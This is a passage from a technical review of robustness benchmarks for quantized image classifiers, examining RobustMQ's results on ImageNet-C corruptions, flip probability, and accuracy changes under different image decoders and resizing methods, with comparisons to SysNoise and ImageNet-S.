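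Noise has no natural order in time, so for the noise sequences flip probability compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame. Xiao and colleagues print only the general formula, but they probably made the same calculation as Hendrycks and Dietterich, because the results are similar. Their baseline ResNet18 scores 0.164 under Gaussian noise and 0.207 under shot noise, close to the 0.175 and 0.219 derived from Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for a ResNet-18. A network that always gave the same answer would score a perfect zero on both flip probability and the relative drop, so both need to be reported with clean accuracy.

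### JPEG storage changes the scores

The released ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested an Inception v3 classifier on these files and on images corrupted in memory and never saved. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities for eight corruptions tested both ways.

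| Corruption | In memory (%) | JPEG files (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | −3.7 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | −4.4 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | −3.3 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | −9.2 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | −7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | −1.5 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 52.4 | −7.6 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | −9.3 |

The files lower accuracy by almost 6 points on average, which the paper tentatively attributes to compression artifacts. At the second-highest contrast severity, accuracy falls by nearly half, from 30.7 to 16.2 percent.

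Storing corrupted images as JPEG files can also change the difference between two networks' scores. The same experiment included an Inception v3 trained on images with Gaussian noise. On images kept in memory, it beat the ordinary network by 27.2 points under Gaussian noise and trailed it by 6.2 under reduced contrast. On the JPEG files, the lead shrank to 3.7 points and the deficit to 0.2.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats "in memory" and "on disk" versions of a corruption as separate corruptions. Xiao and colleagues do not say which version they used, but their results suggest they used the released JPEG files. The mCE of their floating-point ResNet18, calculated from its accuracy under each corruption, is about 85 percent, close to the 84.7 percent that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for a ResNet-18 tested on the JPEG files.

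A tester who corrupts images in memory should fix the random seed so that the baseline and every quantized version receive the same dots, fog and snow. None of these experiments shows how storage affects quantized networks. Running the test on both stored images and images corrupted in memory would be an easy way to find out.

### RobustMQ's results

All 36 quantized networks in RobustMQ have lower mean corruption accuracy than their baselines. This is the benchmark's most consistent result, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the bit-width. The table gives the average change from the baseline over all networks that converged.

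| Bit-width | Networks | Change on clean images (points) | Change on corrupted images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 11 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 3 | −6.9 | −8.9 |

At 8 bits, the networks improved slightly on clean images and got slightly worse on corrupted ones. Fine-tuning on clean images could produce this pattern without any rounding, and RobustMQ has no matched control to rule that out. The gap is about 1.1 points for ResNet18, too large to come from the choice of test images, but only 0.17 points for RegNetX600M with PACT.

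Xiao and colleagues write that a 2-bit network's performance falls far more on corrupted images than on clean ones. ResNet18 with DoReFa loses 8.75 points on clean images and 9.48 on corrupted ones, a modest difference. The gap is much larger in relative terms, because those losses are 12 and 29 percent of the baseline's scores.

The table below gives several measures for ResNet18. The mCE and relative mCE columns are calculated from Xiao and colleagues' accuracies and AlexNet's published errors.

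| ResNet18 | Clean (%) | Mean corruption accuracy (%) | Relative drop (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) | Mean flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 71.06 | 32.78 | 53.9 | 85 | 110 | 0.098 |
| DoReFa, 8-bit | 71.51 | 31.70 | 55.7 | 86 | 115 | 0.106 |
| DoReFa, 4-bit | 70.60 | 30.88 | 56.3 | 88 | 114 | 0.152 |
| DoReFa, 2-bit | 62.31 | 23.30 | 62.6 | 97 | 113 | 0.283 |
| LSQ, 2-bit | 65.97 | 26.42 | 60.0 | 93 | 114 | 0.245 |

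By relative mCE, the 2-bit DoReFa network is slightly more robust than the 8-bit one, although its accuracy on corrupted images is 8.4 percentage points lower. Its clean accuracy is also lower, so it has less accuracy to lose. The relative drop exaggerates the 2-bit network's loss because it divides by that lower clean accuracy. Mean corruption accuracy is the safest main metric for choosing a network to deploy, since it measures how often the network classifies corrupted images correctly.

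The 2-bit DoReFa network is nearly 6 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, but it makes more errors than AlexNet under defocus blur, glass blur, elastic deformation, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Xiao and colleagues rank ResNet first, RegNetX600M second and MobileNetV2 last, the reverse of their ranking under attack. This order holds for ResNet50, whose baseline scores 40.37 percent. But ResNet18's baseline scores 32.78 percent, below those of RegNetX600M (35.48) and MobileNetV2 (33.19), so its size seems to matter as much as its family.

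### Predictions that flip

Quantization can sharply increase flip probability even when accuracy falls only slightly. ResNet18 with PACT at 4 bits is only 0.65 points less accurate than its baseline on clean images and 2.42 points less accurate on corrupted ones, but its mean flip probability is 0.182, almost double the baseline's. With DoReFa at 2 bits, the probability is 0.283, nearly triple the baseline's. This means about eight or nine changes of prediction over 30 comparisons instead of three. In a video application, such a network could repeatedly change its prediction for an object that hardly moves.

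The gentlest sequences show the largest increases. These are results for the baseline and the 2-bit DoReFa version of ResNet18:

| Sequence | 32-bit | DoReFa, 2-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.207 | 0.335 | 1.6 |
| Snow | 0.091 | 0.335 | 3.7 |
| Translation | 0.068 | 0.223 | 3.3 |
| Brightness | 0.039 | 0.233 | 6.0 |
| Zoom blur | 0.049 | 0.318 | 6.5 |

Neighboring frames in the brightness and zoom sequences are almost identical, so the floating-point network's prediction rarely changes. With coarse quantization, a tiny change can push an activation across a rounding boundary and move it by a full step. The 2-bit network's predictions may also be less confident to begin with, which would make them easier to change.

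Xiao and colleagues conclude that shot noise causes the most flips in every network and brightness the fewest, but their figures contradict this at low bit-widths. Snow causes as many flips as shot noise in the 2-bit DoReFa network and slightly more in the 2-bit LSQ network. Translation causes fewer flips than brightness in both.

### Which corruption is the most harmful?

Xiao and colleagues call impulse noise the most harmful corruption for quantized ResNets and RegNetX600M, and glass blur the most harmful for MobileNetV2. They rank corruptions by the drop in a network's accuracy divided by its accuracy on clean images. Each network's clean accuracy is the same for every corruption, so the ranking puts the corruption with the lowest accuracy first.

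A corruption can rank first on this measure for reasons unrelated to quantization. Under impulse noise, the quantized ResNet18 networks lose an average of 76.3 percent of their clean accuracy, while the floating-point ResNet18 loses 72.2 percent. Most of the loss therefore occurs even at full precision. The floating-point network scores lowest on impulse noise and second lowest on glass blur.

To find the damage that comes with quantization, the tester has to compare the two networks under the same corruption. The loss can be expressed in points or as a share of the baseline's accuracy. For ResNet18 with LSQ at 2 bits, the results are as follows:

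| Corruption | 32-bit (%) | LSQ, 2-bit (%) | Loss (points) | Share of baseline accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 39.59 | 30.59 | 9.00 | 22.7 |
| Contrast | 34.32 | 25.92 | 8.40 | 24.5 |
| Fog | 36.78 | 28.54 | 8.24 | 22.4 |
| Defocus blur | 28.34 | 20.79 | 7.55 | 26.6 |
| Impulse noise | 19.76 | 12.70 | 7.06 | 35.7 |
| Glass blur | 21.88 | 18.62 | 3.26 | 14.9 |
| Elastic deformation | 38.50 | 35.49 | 3.01 | 7.8 |

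Compared with the unquantized version, the quantized network loses the most points of accuracy on pixelated images and the largest share of accuracy on images with impulse noise. The loss under glass blur is among the smallest by either measure. Quantization lowers accuracy by 5.09 points on clean images but only 3.26 under glass blur, where both versions do badly.

"Most harmful" can therefore answer three different questions:

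- Under which corruption will the deployed network be least accurate?
- Under which corruption does choosing the quantized network cost the most extra errors?
- Under which corruption does it lose the largest share of what the baseline could do?

RobustMQ has 11 converged quantized versions of ResNet18. The number of them for which each corruption comes first is:

| Corruption | Lowest accuracy | Most points lost to baseline | Largest share lost to baseline |
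|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Defocus blur | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Contrast | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pixelation | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Glass blur | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some corruptions rank first by only a small margin. At 4 bits with LSQ, for example, defocus blur lowers accuracy by 11.7 percent relative to the baseline, and impulse noise lowers it by 11.2 percent. The ranking also depends on the quantization method. At 8 bits, LSQ loses 2.60 points under reduced contrast and 1.42 under impulse noise. DoReFa and PACT show the opposite order, losing less than a point under reduced contrast and about 1.8 under impulse noise.

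The same confusion affects the ranking of corruption groups. Xiao and colleagues find noise the most damaging, followed by blur, weather (without brightness) and digital corruptions, but the floating-point ResNet18 has the same order. The 2-bit LSQ version's extra loss relative to the floating-point model is largest for digital corruptions, averaging 6.8 points, and smallest for blur, averaging 5.7.

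Measuring the extra loss from quantization in percentage points makes hard corruptions look mild, because a network with 20 percent accuracy can lose at most 20 points. If the loss is instead given as a share of baseline accuracy, a small loss looks large when the baseline is low. A table of accuracy before and after quantization for every corruption lets readers calculate either measure.

The claim about glass blur has not been tested this way for MobileNetV2. Its quantized versions lose an average of 73 percent of their clean accuracy under glass blur, but Xiao and colleagues' tables include no matching figure for the floating-point version, so the architecture could perform poorly on glass blur at every precision.

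### Newer results on ImageNet-C

The results differ again for the 4-bit DeiT-Small tested by Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues. Reduced contrast caused the largest extra loss, both in points and as a share of the baseline's accuracy. Impulse noise caused the smallest of the four corruptions they report for this network, at 3.90 points or 12 percent. Accuracy was lowest under shot noise. The order may differ over all 15 corruptions and at milder severities. The researchers also found that the gap between the quantized and floating-point networks widened as severity rose.

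Reduced contrast thus stands out in two quite different kinds of quantized network, possibly because it shrinks the differences between parts of an image while much of the rounding error stays the same size. Neither study tested this explanation.

Kwon, Suh and colleagues (2025) provide the best addition to RobustMQ for 2-bit networks in *Frequency Composition for Compressed and Domain-Adaptive Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet50 at full precision and with 2-bit weights and activations, using LSQ and LQ, which learns an unevenly spaced grid, for the 2-bit versions. They repeated the training on images filtered to remove fine detail. Each pair in the table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet, then on ImageNet-C.

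| Training images | 32-bit (%) | LSQ, 2-bit (%) | LQ, 2-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 66.96 / 27.74 | 60.14 / 19.76 | 63.35 / 22.44 |
| Some detail removed | 64.91 / 29.76 | 58.55 / 20.82 | 61.83 / 25.06 |
| Most detail removed | 59.26 / 30.40 | 50.61 / 21.90 | 55.51 / 25.23 |

The first row supports RobustMQ's finding. With LSQ, the 2-bit network loses 29 percent of the baseline's accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 27 percent for the same method, architecture and bit-width in RobustMQ. The losses are similar even though Kwon and colleagues' baseline is almost 10 points less accurate on clean images than RobustMQ's. LQ loses only 19 percent at 2 bits, so the loss depends on the grid as well as the number of bits.

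Kwon and colleagues argue that a low-precision network has limited capacity and benefits from relying on smooth shapes. Their ImageNet results support this only weakly. Removing some detail from the training images raises accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points for LSQ and 2.6 for LQ, but also by 2.0 for the 32-bit network. Most of the benefit seems to come from the altered training images, whatever the network's precision. All three networks also lose accuracy on clean images.

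Their full method adapts the network during testing by using incoming images to update the averages and variances in batch normalization, treating smooth shapes and fine detail separately. With it, quantized versions of ResNet-18 scored up to 5.06 points higher on ImageNet-C than full-precision versions that used existing adaptation methods. This comparison mixes the effects of precision, filtered training and the new adaptation method. Scores with adaptation should also be reported separately from RobustMQ's, because an adapting network can learn about a corruption from the unlabeled test images.

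### A study in which compression seemed to help

The most favorable recent results come from smaller images. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, adapted ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 networks trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed each network in 15 ways. These methods combined 8-bit quantization with pruning, which set half the weights to zero, and clustering, which made groups of weights share one of 16 values.

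The tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have the same 15 types of corruption and five severities as ImageNet-C. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks enlarged them sevenfold in each dimension. A single noisy pixel therefore became a block of 49 pixels, much larger than the fine dots of noise in ImageNet-C.

Their mCE compares each compressed network with its uncompressed version, so 100 means no change and lower is better. On each dataset, 69 percent of the compressed networks scored 100 or below. The table gives averages over the three architectures for six of the settings.

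| Setting | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 mCE | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2 | 100 | 69.1 | 100 |
| 8-bit quantization after training | 84.2 | 105.5 | 64.4 | 109.0 |
| Quantization-aware training | 88.3 | 88.1 | 72.7 | 94.6 |
| Quantization-aware training, then 8-bit conversion | 73.5 | 141.8 | 58.5 | 117.2 |
| Pruning alone | 88.2 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 98.0 |
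| Clustering alone | 87.6 | 89.6 | 69.7 | 96.5 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness. Their figures suggest that further training explains much of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, pruning and clustering, which involve no quantization, helped about as much as quantization-aware training did. All three methods require fine-tuning and raised clean accuracy. Post-training quantization required no fine-tuning, and on average it made the networks worse on both datasets.

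Quantization-aware training helped less on corrupted images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average clean error by about a fifth, from 14.8 to 11.7 percent, and the mean corruption error (mCE) by about an eighth. The networks became better classifiers in general, but the figures show no additional resistance to corruption. A matched control would have been a fairer reference.

For comparison, the three 8-bit versions of ResNet18 in RobustMQ would score between 101 and 102 on this scale, relative to their own baseline. This loss is small and well inside the range that Da Silva and colleagues found among their compression settings.

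A fault in the conversion software is a likelier cause than the bit-width for the very poor results of networks that had quantization-aware training and were then converted to 8 bits. In the worst case, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, mCE reached 201.7 and clean accuracy fell to 62.89 percent. The same conversion barely affected networks that had clustering as well as quantization-aware training, whose average mCE was 89.9 before conversion and 89.7 after. A tester would have seen the problem in the low clean accuracy before using any corrupted images.

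## Testing with different image decoders and resizing methods

A network can lose accuracy even on an undamaged photograph if the device decodes or resizes the image with different software than was used in training. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of such mismatches, gives the example of a network trained on images loaded with DALI, NVIDIA's image-loading library for graphics processors, and deployed on a Huawei chip with its own decoder.

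When Xiao and colleagues changed the image decoder and resizing method, the accuracy of their quantized ResNet18 networks varied three to four times as much as the baseline's. They attribute this to quantization, but results from unquantized networks suggest that most of the difference at 4 to 8 bits comes from the images used in training.

### From a JPEG file to pixels

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from color, divides each into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and describes every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It stores the strength of each pattern as a rounded integer. The decoder unpacks the integers, scales them back up and adds the patterns together. This last step, the inverse discrete cosine transform, takes most of the computing:

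f(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk / 16] cos[(2n + 1)πl / 16]

Here f(m, n) is the value in row m and column n, and F(k, l) is the strength of one pattern. The indices run from 0 to 7, α(0) is √(1/8), and every other α is √(2/8).

The formula has one exact answer, but libraries compute it in different ways. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that some use a faster version that slightly lowers image quality. Suppose that F(0, 0) is 804 and all the other strengths are zero. Every value in the block is then 804/8, or 100.5, and the decoder adds a constant 128 to get 228.5. A program that computes 228.4999 stores 228, while one that computes 228.5001 stores 229, so the whole block differs by one brightness step.

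The decoder then converts brightness and color into red, green and blue, which involves more rounding. For a format common in video hardware, *SysNoise* lists two formulas for red, where Y is the brightness and V is one of the two color values:

R = 1.164383 (Y − 16) + 1.596027 (V − 128), rounded to the nearest integer

R = [298 (Y − 16) + 409 (V − 128) + 128] / 256, rounded down

The second formula is an approximation that needs only integers. With Y = 63 and V = 208, the first formula gives 182 and the second gives 183. Hardware decoders also tend to store color at a lower resolution than brightness, and they can fill in the missing color values in different ways.

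### Four ways to resize an image

The usual ImageNet test shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long and then cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels. The new pixels rarely line up with the old ones, so the software has to calculate their values. Four methods are common:

- **Nearest-neighbor** resizing copies the closest original pixel and ignores the others.
- **Bilinear** resizing takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones.
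- **Cubic** resizing fits a smooth surface to the 16 surrounding pixels. It usually keeps edges sharper than bilinear resizing, but it can make the two sides of an edge too bright and too dark.
- **Area** resizing averages all the original pixels that the new pixel covers and counts partly covered ones in proportion.

If a point lies a fraction a of the way from the left pixels to the right ones and a fraction b of the way from the top to the bottom, the bilinear value is:

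f = (1 − b) [(1 − a) × top left + a × top right] + b [(1 − a) × bottom left + a × bottom right]

Here is a grid of 16 brightness values to shrink to two rows and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 2 | 30 | 70 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 90 | 90 | 255 | 255 |

When an image is shrunk to half its width and height, each new pixel covers a block of four old ones. Area resizing averages the four. Nearest-neighbor resizing copies one of them, but all four are equally close to the block's center, so which one is copied depends on the library. OpenCV copies the upper-left pixel, and Pillow, the usual image library for Python, copies the lower-right one.

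| New pixel | Area | Nearest-neighbor, OpenCV | Nearest-neighbor, Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Top right | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Bottom left | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bottom right | 128 | 0 | 255 |

The resizing methods disagree mainly where the image has fine detail. In an extreme case from Wang and colleagues, nearest-neighbor resizing turns a pattern of 6 by 6 pixels entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. This shows that resizing can change a pixel by much more than one step, which they give as the maximum for systematic noise. That limit may hold for decoding.

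Even methods with the same name differ between libraries. Pillow's bilinear method averages over a wider area the more it shrinks the image, while OpenCV's always uses four pixels. If the image shrinks to a third of its width and height, each new pixel falls exactly on the middle pixel of a block of nine, and OpenCV copies that pixel and doesn't use the other eight. The libraries' cubic and Lanczos methods differ in the same way (Lanczos resembles cubic but uses more pixels). Shrunken images from Pillow are therefore smoother than OpenCV's, which keep more jagged detail.

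### ImageNet-S and SysNoise

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S to measure these effects. It contains the ImageNet validation images decoded with Pillow, OpenCV and the video tool FFmpeg, and resized with the nearest-neighbor, bilinear and cubic methods of Pillow and OpenCV. It varies either the decoder or the resizing method while keeping the other fixed. Unlike ImageNet-C, which uses JPEG files, ImageNet-S stores images as plain arrays of numbers, so saving them adds no compression damage.

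Across 13 floating-point networks, switching between the three decoders changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points. The resizing method mattered much more, with a gap of 1.2 to 2.0 points between the best and worst methods for each network. Larger networks within a family were usually more stable.

*SysNoise* also tests the rest of the deployment software, including color conversion, lower numerical precision and a rounding choice in the network's pooling layers, which shrink the arrays of activations. In a ResNet, one such layer reduces 112 rows to 55.5 + 1, and the software rounds the 55.5 down or up, so a network trained with 56 rows may run with 57 on the device. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by networks trained on images prepared with DALI. The resizing column gives the average loss, then the worst.

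| Network | Decoding | Resizing | Color conversion | 8-bit rounding | Pooling | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.02 | 1.01 / 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.75 / 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39 | 1.48 / 2.43 | 0.07 | 0.77 | – | 5.03 |
| MCUNet (for microcontrollers) | 0.41 | 4.02 / 9.31 | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| Swin-Tiny (a vision transformer) | 0.18 | 0.42 / 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.76 | – | 4.93 |

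The smallest network is by far the most sensitive to resizing, which matters because small networks are the ones that developers put on devices.

The losses of about a point attributed to decoding probably come mostly from resizing, because the comparison with DALI changes both the decoder and the resizing method. Wang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 scores 78.14 percent with DALI and 77.40 percent with Pillow's decoder and bilinear resizing. Keeping Pillow's decoder but switching to OpenCV's bilinear resizing raises the score to 78.00 percent. This would reconcile the losses with ImageNet-S, where the choice of decoder hardly mattered.

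### RobustMQ's stability score

Xiao and colleagues used the same three decoders and a longer list of resizing methods, six from Pillow and five from OpenCV, which makes 14 settings in all. For each network they report the average accuracy and its standard deviation over the settings:

deviation = √[ Σₛ (Aₛ − Ā)² / 13 ]

Here Aₛ is the accuracy under setting s, and Ā is the average accuracy over all 14 settings. A lower standard deviation means a more stable network, and Tang and colleagues negate it so that a higher score is better.

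These are the results for ResNet18 at full precision and quantized with LSQ, in percent:

| Setting | 32-bit | LSQ, 8-bit | LSQ, 4-bit | LSQ, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 70.21 | 70.73 | 69.82 | 65.01 |
| Pillow nearest-neighbor | 69.15 | 66.07 | 64.79 | 59.48 |
| Pillow box | 70.64 | 69.77 | 68.85 | 63.74 |
| Pillow Hamming | 70.73 | 70.64 | 69.57 | 64.79 |
| Pillow cubic | 70.66 | 70.73 | 69.77 | 65.04 |
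| Pillow Lanczos | 70.78 | 70.42 | 69.46 | 64.48 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 70.82 | 69.67 | 68.71 | 63.58 |
| OpenCV nearest-neighbor | 69.21 | 66.05 | 64.74 | 59.44 |
| OpenCV area | 70.71 | 70.73 | 69.76 | 64.95 |
| OpenCV cubic | 70.53 | 67.95 | 67.01 | 62.15 |
| OpenCV Lanczos | 70.21 | 67.09 | 66.51 | 61.56 |
| Pillow decoder | 70.21 | 70.73 | 69.82 | 65.01 |
| OpenCV decoder | 70.22 | 70.72 | 69.85 | 65.01 |
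| FFmpeg decoder | 70.22 | 70.68 | 69.87 | 65.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.05 |

Nearest-neighbor resizing is the worst for every network in the table, and the choice of decoder makes almost no difference. Across all 11 quantized versions of ResNet18, the deviation runs from 1.69 for DoReFa at 6 bits to 2.32 for DoReFa at 2 bits. Xiao and colleagues write that every quantized ResNet18 is at least 3.43 times as unstable as the baseline, but 1.69 divided by 0.53 is 3.19. The other architectures show a similar gap:

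| Architecture | Baseline deviation | Quantized deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.53 | 1.69–2.32 |
| ResNet50 | 0.49 | 1.60–2.18 |
| RegNetX600M | 0.57 | 1.46–1.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.70–1.98 |

The score depends on which settings are on the list. "Pillow bilinear" and "Pillow decoder" are the same combination of decoder and resizing method, so they have identical accuracies for every ResNet18 and the score counts that combination twice. The other two decoders give nearly the same accuracy. Without the three decoder entries, the deviation rises from 0.53 to 0.61 for the baseline and from 1.82 to 1.92 for the 8-bit LSQ network. The two nearest-neighbor entries have a larger effect, contributing 69 percent of the squared deviations for the baseline and 53 percent for the 8-bit LSQ network, so a developer who never uses nearest-neighbor resizing will see much less variation.

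A device normally uses one setting, and the deviation does not show how a network will perform with that setting. The 8-bit LSQ network, for example, is 0.52 points more accurate than the baseline with Pillow bilinear resizing but 1.15 points less accurate with OpenCV bilinear resizing. The full list of accuracies is more useful than the deviation for choosing a network. The lowest accuracy among the settings a device might use is a better single-number summary.

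### Quantization or training images?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantization makes networks sensitive to systematic noise, and more so at lower bit-widths, but instability barely changes between 8 and 4 bits. Averaged over the eleven networks that converged at each of these bit-widths, the deviation is 1.71 at 8 bits, 1.69 at 6 and 1.72 at 4, compared with 0.53 for the same networks' baselines. If rounding were the main cause, coarser rounding should cause clearly more instability, but almost the entire increase appears between 32 and 8 bits, where the rounding is finest.

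The baselines and the quantized networks also differ in their further training, and that training may have used differently resized images. Wang and colleagues showed the effect this can have by training floating-point ResNet-50 networks on images resized by different methods and testing each network on all six methods in ImageNet-S.

Their network trained with Pillow bilinear resizing scored 76.57 percent when tested the same way. It lost 4.4 points under Pillow nearest-neighbor and 2.5 under OpenCV cubic. RobustMQ's 8-bit LSQ ResNet18 lost 4.7 and 2.8 points from its own Pillow bilinear score. The two networks' accuracy also changed by similar amounts under the other methods. The next table shows each network's change in accuracy from its Pillow bilinear score, in points, with the standard deviation over the six methods in the last column.

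| Network | Pillow nearest | Pillow cubic | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV cubic | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 32-bit, trained with Pillow bilinear | −4.40 | −0.06 | −4.48 | −1.23 | −2.50 | 2.02 |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit, from a Microsoft collection | −4.99 | −0.11 | −4.99 | −1.35 | −2.82 | 2.27 |
| RobustMQ ResNet18, LSQ, 8-bit | −4.66 | 0.00 | −4.68 | −1.06 | −2.78 | 2.17 |
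| RobustMQ ResNet18, LSQ, 4-bit | −5.03 | −0.05 | −5.08 | −1.11 | −2.81 | 2.33 |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit, trained with OpenCV bilinear | −0.57 | +0.61 | −0.59 | +0.84 | +0.60 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18, 32-bit, from ImageNet-S | −0.81 | +0.41 | −0.88 | +0.68 | +0.37 | 0.66 |
| RobustMQ ResNet18, 32-bit | −1.06 | +0.45 | −1.00 | +0.61 | +0.32 | 0.74 |

The first four networks respond to resizing in nearly the same way, although two of them are floating-point. RobustMQ's quantized networks are in this group, but its baseline is in a second group, made up of the last three networks.

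Changing only a floating-point network's training images from Pillow bilinear to OpenCV bilinear lowered its deviation by 1.39 points, from 2.02 to 0.63. Over the same six methods, RobustMQ's 8-bit LSQ ResNet18 differs from its baseline by 1.43 points. Pre-processing in training could therefore explain nearly all of that 1.43-point difference without any contribution from rounding.

Pillow's smoother images may explain the difference. A network trained only on smoothly shrunk images is exposed to little of the jagged detail that nearest-neighbor resizing and OpenCV's cubic method leave behind. OpenCV's bilinear images contain some of that detail, so a network trained on them performs better with both methods.

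### Where the baseline may have come from

Xiao and colleagues do not name the decoder or resizing method they used in training. The quantized networks started from the baselines, but they could have adapted to new images during fine-tuning. In their related benchmark, Tang and colleagues describe their training crops, flips and color changes in detail but do not name an image library. They note that Pillow bilinear is the default in the official example code for PyTorch, the most common software for training such networks, so it would be a natural choice for fine-tuning.

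RobustMQ's 32-bit ResNet18 baseline seems to have been trained on images prepared with DALI or something like it. Its results closely match those of the ImageNet-S ResNet-18 in the table above. Wang and colleagues say they trained that network and 12 others with Pillow bilinear resizing, but all 13 score highest with DALI. The ResNet-50 among them loses only 0.63 points with Pillow nearest-neighbor resizing, while the ResNet-50 they trained on Pillow bilinear images for the later experiment loses 4.40.

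*SysNoise* gives clean accuracies of 64.94, 70.26, 73.12 and 75.84 percent for its four MobileNetV2 networks, which match the DALI scores for the four in ImageNet-S. It also states that DALI prepared their training images. The ImageNet-S paper's statement about Pillow is therefore probably a mistake, at least for the MobileNetV2 networks and perhaps for all 13 networks.

RobustMQ's ResNet baselines may be the ones in MQBench, and three of MQBench's developers also worked on ImageNet-S. If the baselines and the ImageNet-S networks came from a shared collection of DALI-trained networks, that would explain their resemblance. It would also explain why Xiao and colleagues' floating-point RegNetX600M is the least stable of the four baselines while its quantized versions are the most stable of the quantized networks, a result they call surprising. If the baselines and the quantized versions were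 trained on differently resized images, there is no reason to expect the two rankings to agree.

Every ResNet18 in RobustMQ, quantized or not, scores higher in the clean test than under any of the 14 settings. At 4 to 8 bits, the quantized versions score 0.54 to 0.72 points higher in the clean test than with Pillow bilinear. If they had been trained with exactly that setting, the two scores should be about the same. The clean test must have used some other combination of software or cropping, and the fine-tuning may have used it too. The comparison supports the idea that the quantized networks were trained on smoothly shrunk images of some kind, but it cannot identify the library.

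### How strong is the inference?

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, while RobustMQ tabulates accuracies for each resizing method only for ResNet18. Smaller networks tend to be less stable, so some of the remaining difference between the two papers' results may come from network size.

Their table also has a row that looks wrong. The network trained with OpenCV cubic resizing scores higher when tested with Pillow cubic (76.51 percent) than with the method it was trained on (74.82 percent). Its scores on all six tests are within 0.16 points of those of the network trained with Pillow cubic, so the two runs may have used the same images by mistake. The two bilinear rows show the expected pattern. Each row comes from a single training run, but run-to-run variation of a few tenths of a point could not produce losses of 4 or 5 points.

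At 2 bits, rounding probably adds some instability. When the bit width drops from 8 to 2, the deviation rises from 1.82 to 2.05 for ResNet18 with LSQ, from 1.95 to 2.32 for ResNet18 with DoReFa, and from 1.69 to 2.18 for ResNet50 with LSQ. These increases are much smaller than the gap between the baselines and the 8-bit networks.

*SysNoise* quantizes trained networks directly, so its results show the effect of rounding without retraining. Converting ResNet-50 to 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.06 points when nothing else changed. Adding 8-bit rounding to a network already affected by other mismatches lowered accuracy by 1.09 points. Rounding can therefore amplify other noise, which gives some support to Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

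The amplified loss is still too small to explain their result. Under Pillow nearest-neighbor resizing, the 8-bit LSQ ResNet18 loses 3.6 points more than the baseline, and an interaction of about one point would account for less than a third of that. The *SysNoise* figure also comes from one network, and its other mismatches include the change in pooling, which RobustMQ does not test.

Two experiments could identify the main cause. The first, which needs less compute, would quantize RobustMQ's baseline to 8 bits after training, with no fine-tuning, and test it under all 14 settings. If its deviation stays near 0.53, rounding is not the main cause. The second would test a matched control trained on the same decoded and resized images as the quantized networks. If its deviation is near 1.8, the training images are the main cause. Until someone runs such a test, the pre-processing explanation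 remains an inference from published tables, though it is well supported at 4 to 8 bits.

A difference in training images could also affect RobustMQ's other comparisons with its baselines. Networks trained on smoother images may respond differently to pixel noise, blur or the fine changes made by an adversarial attack. The published results do not show how large this effect is or which networks it favors.

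### Training on mixed resizing methods

Training can remove most of the instability, whatever its cause. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 using one of the six resizing methods, picked at random, at each training step. The table compares it with four networks, each trained with a single method.

| Resizing in training | Accuracy with Pillow bilinear (%) | Lowest of six (%) | Average of six (%) | Deviation |
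|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 72.09 | 74.46 | 2.02 |
| Pillow cubic | 76.31 | 72.83 | 74.85 | 1.68 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 75.25 | 75.99 | 0.63 |
| Pillow nearest-neighbor | 74.87 | 74.87 | 75.74 | 0.46 |
| Mixed | 76.15 | 75.79 | 76.16 | 0.27 |

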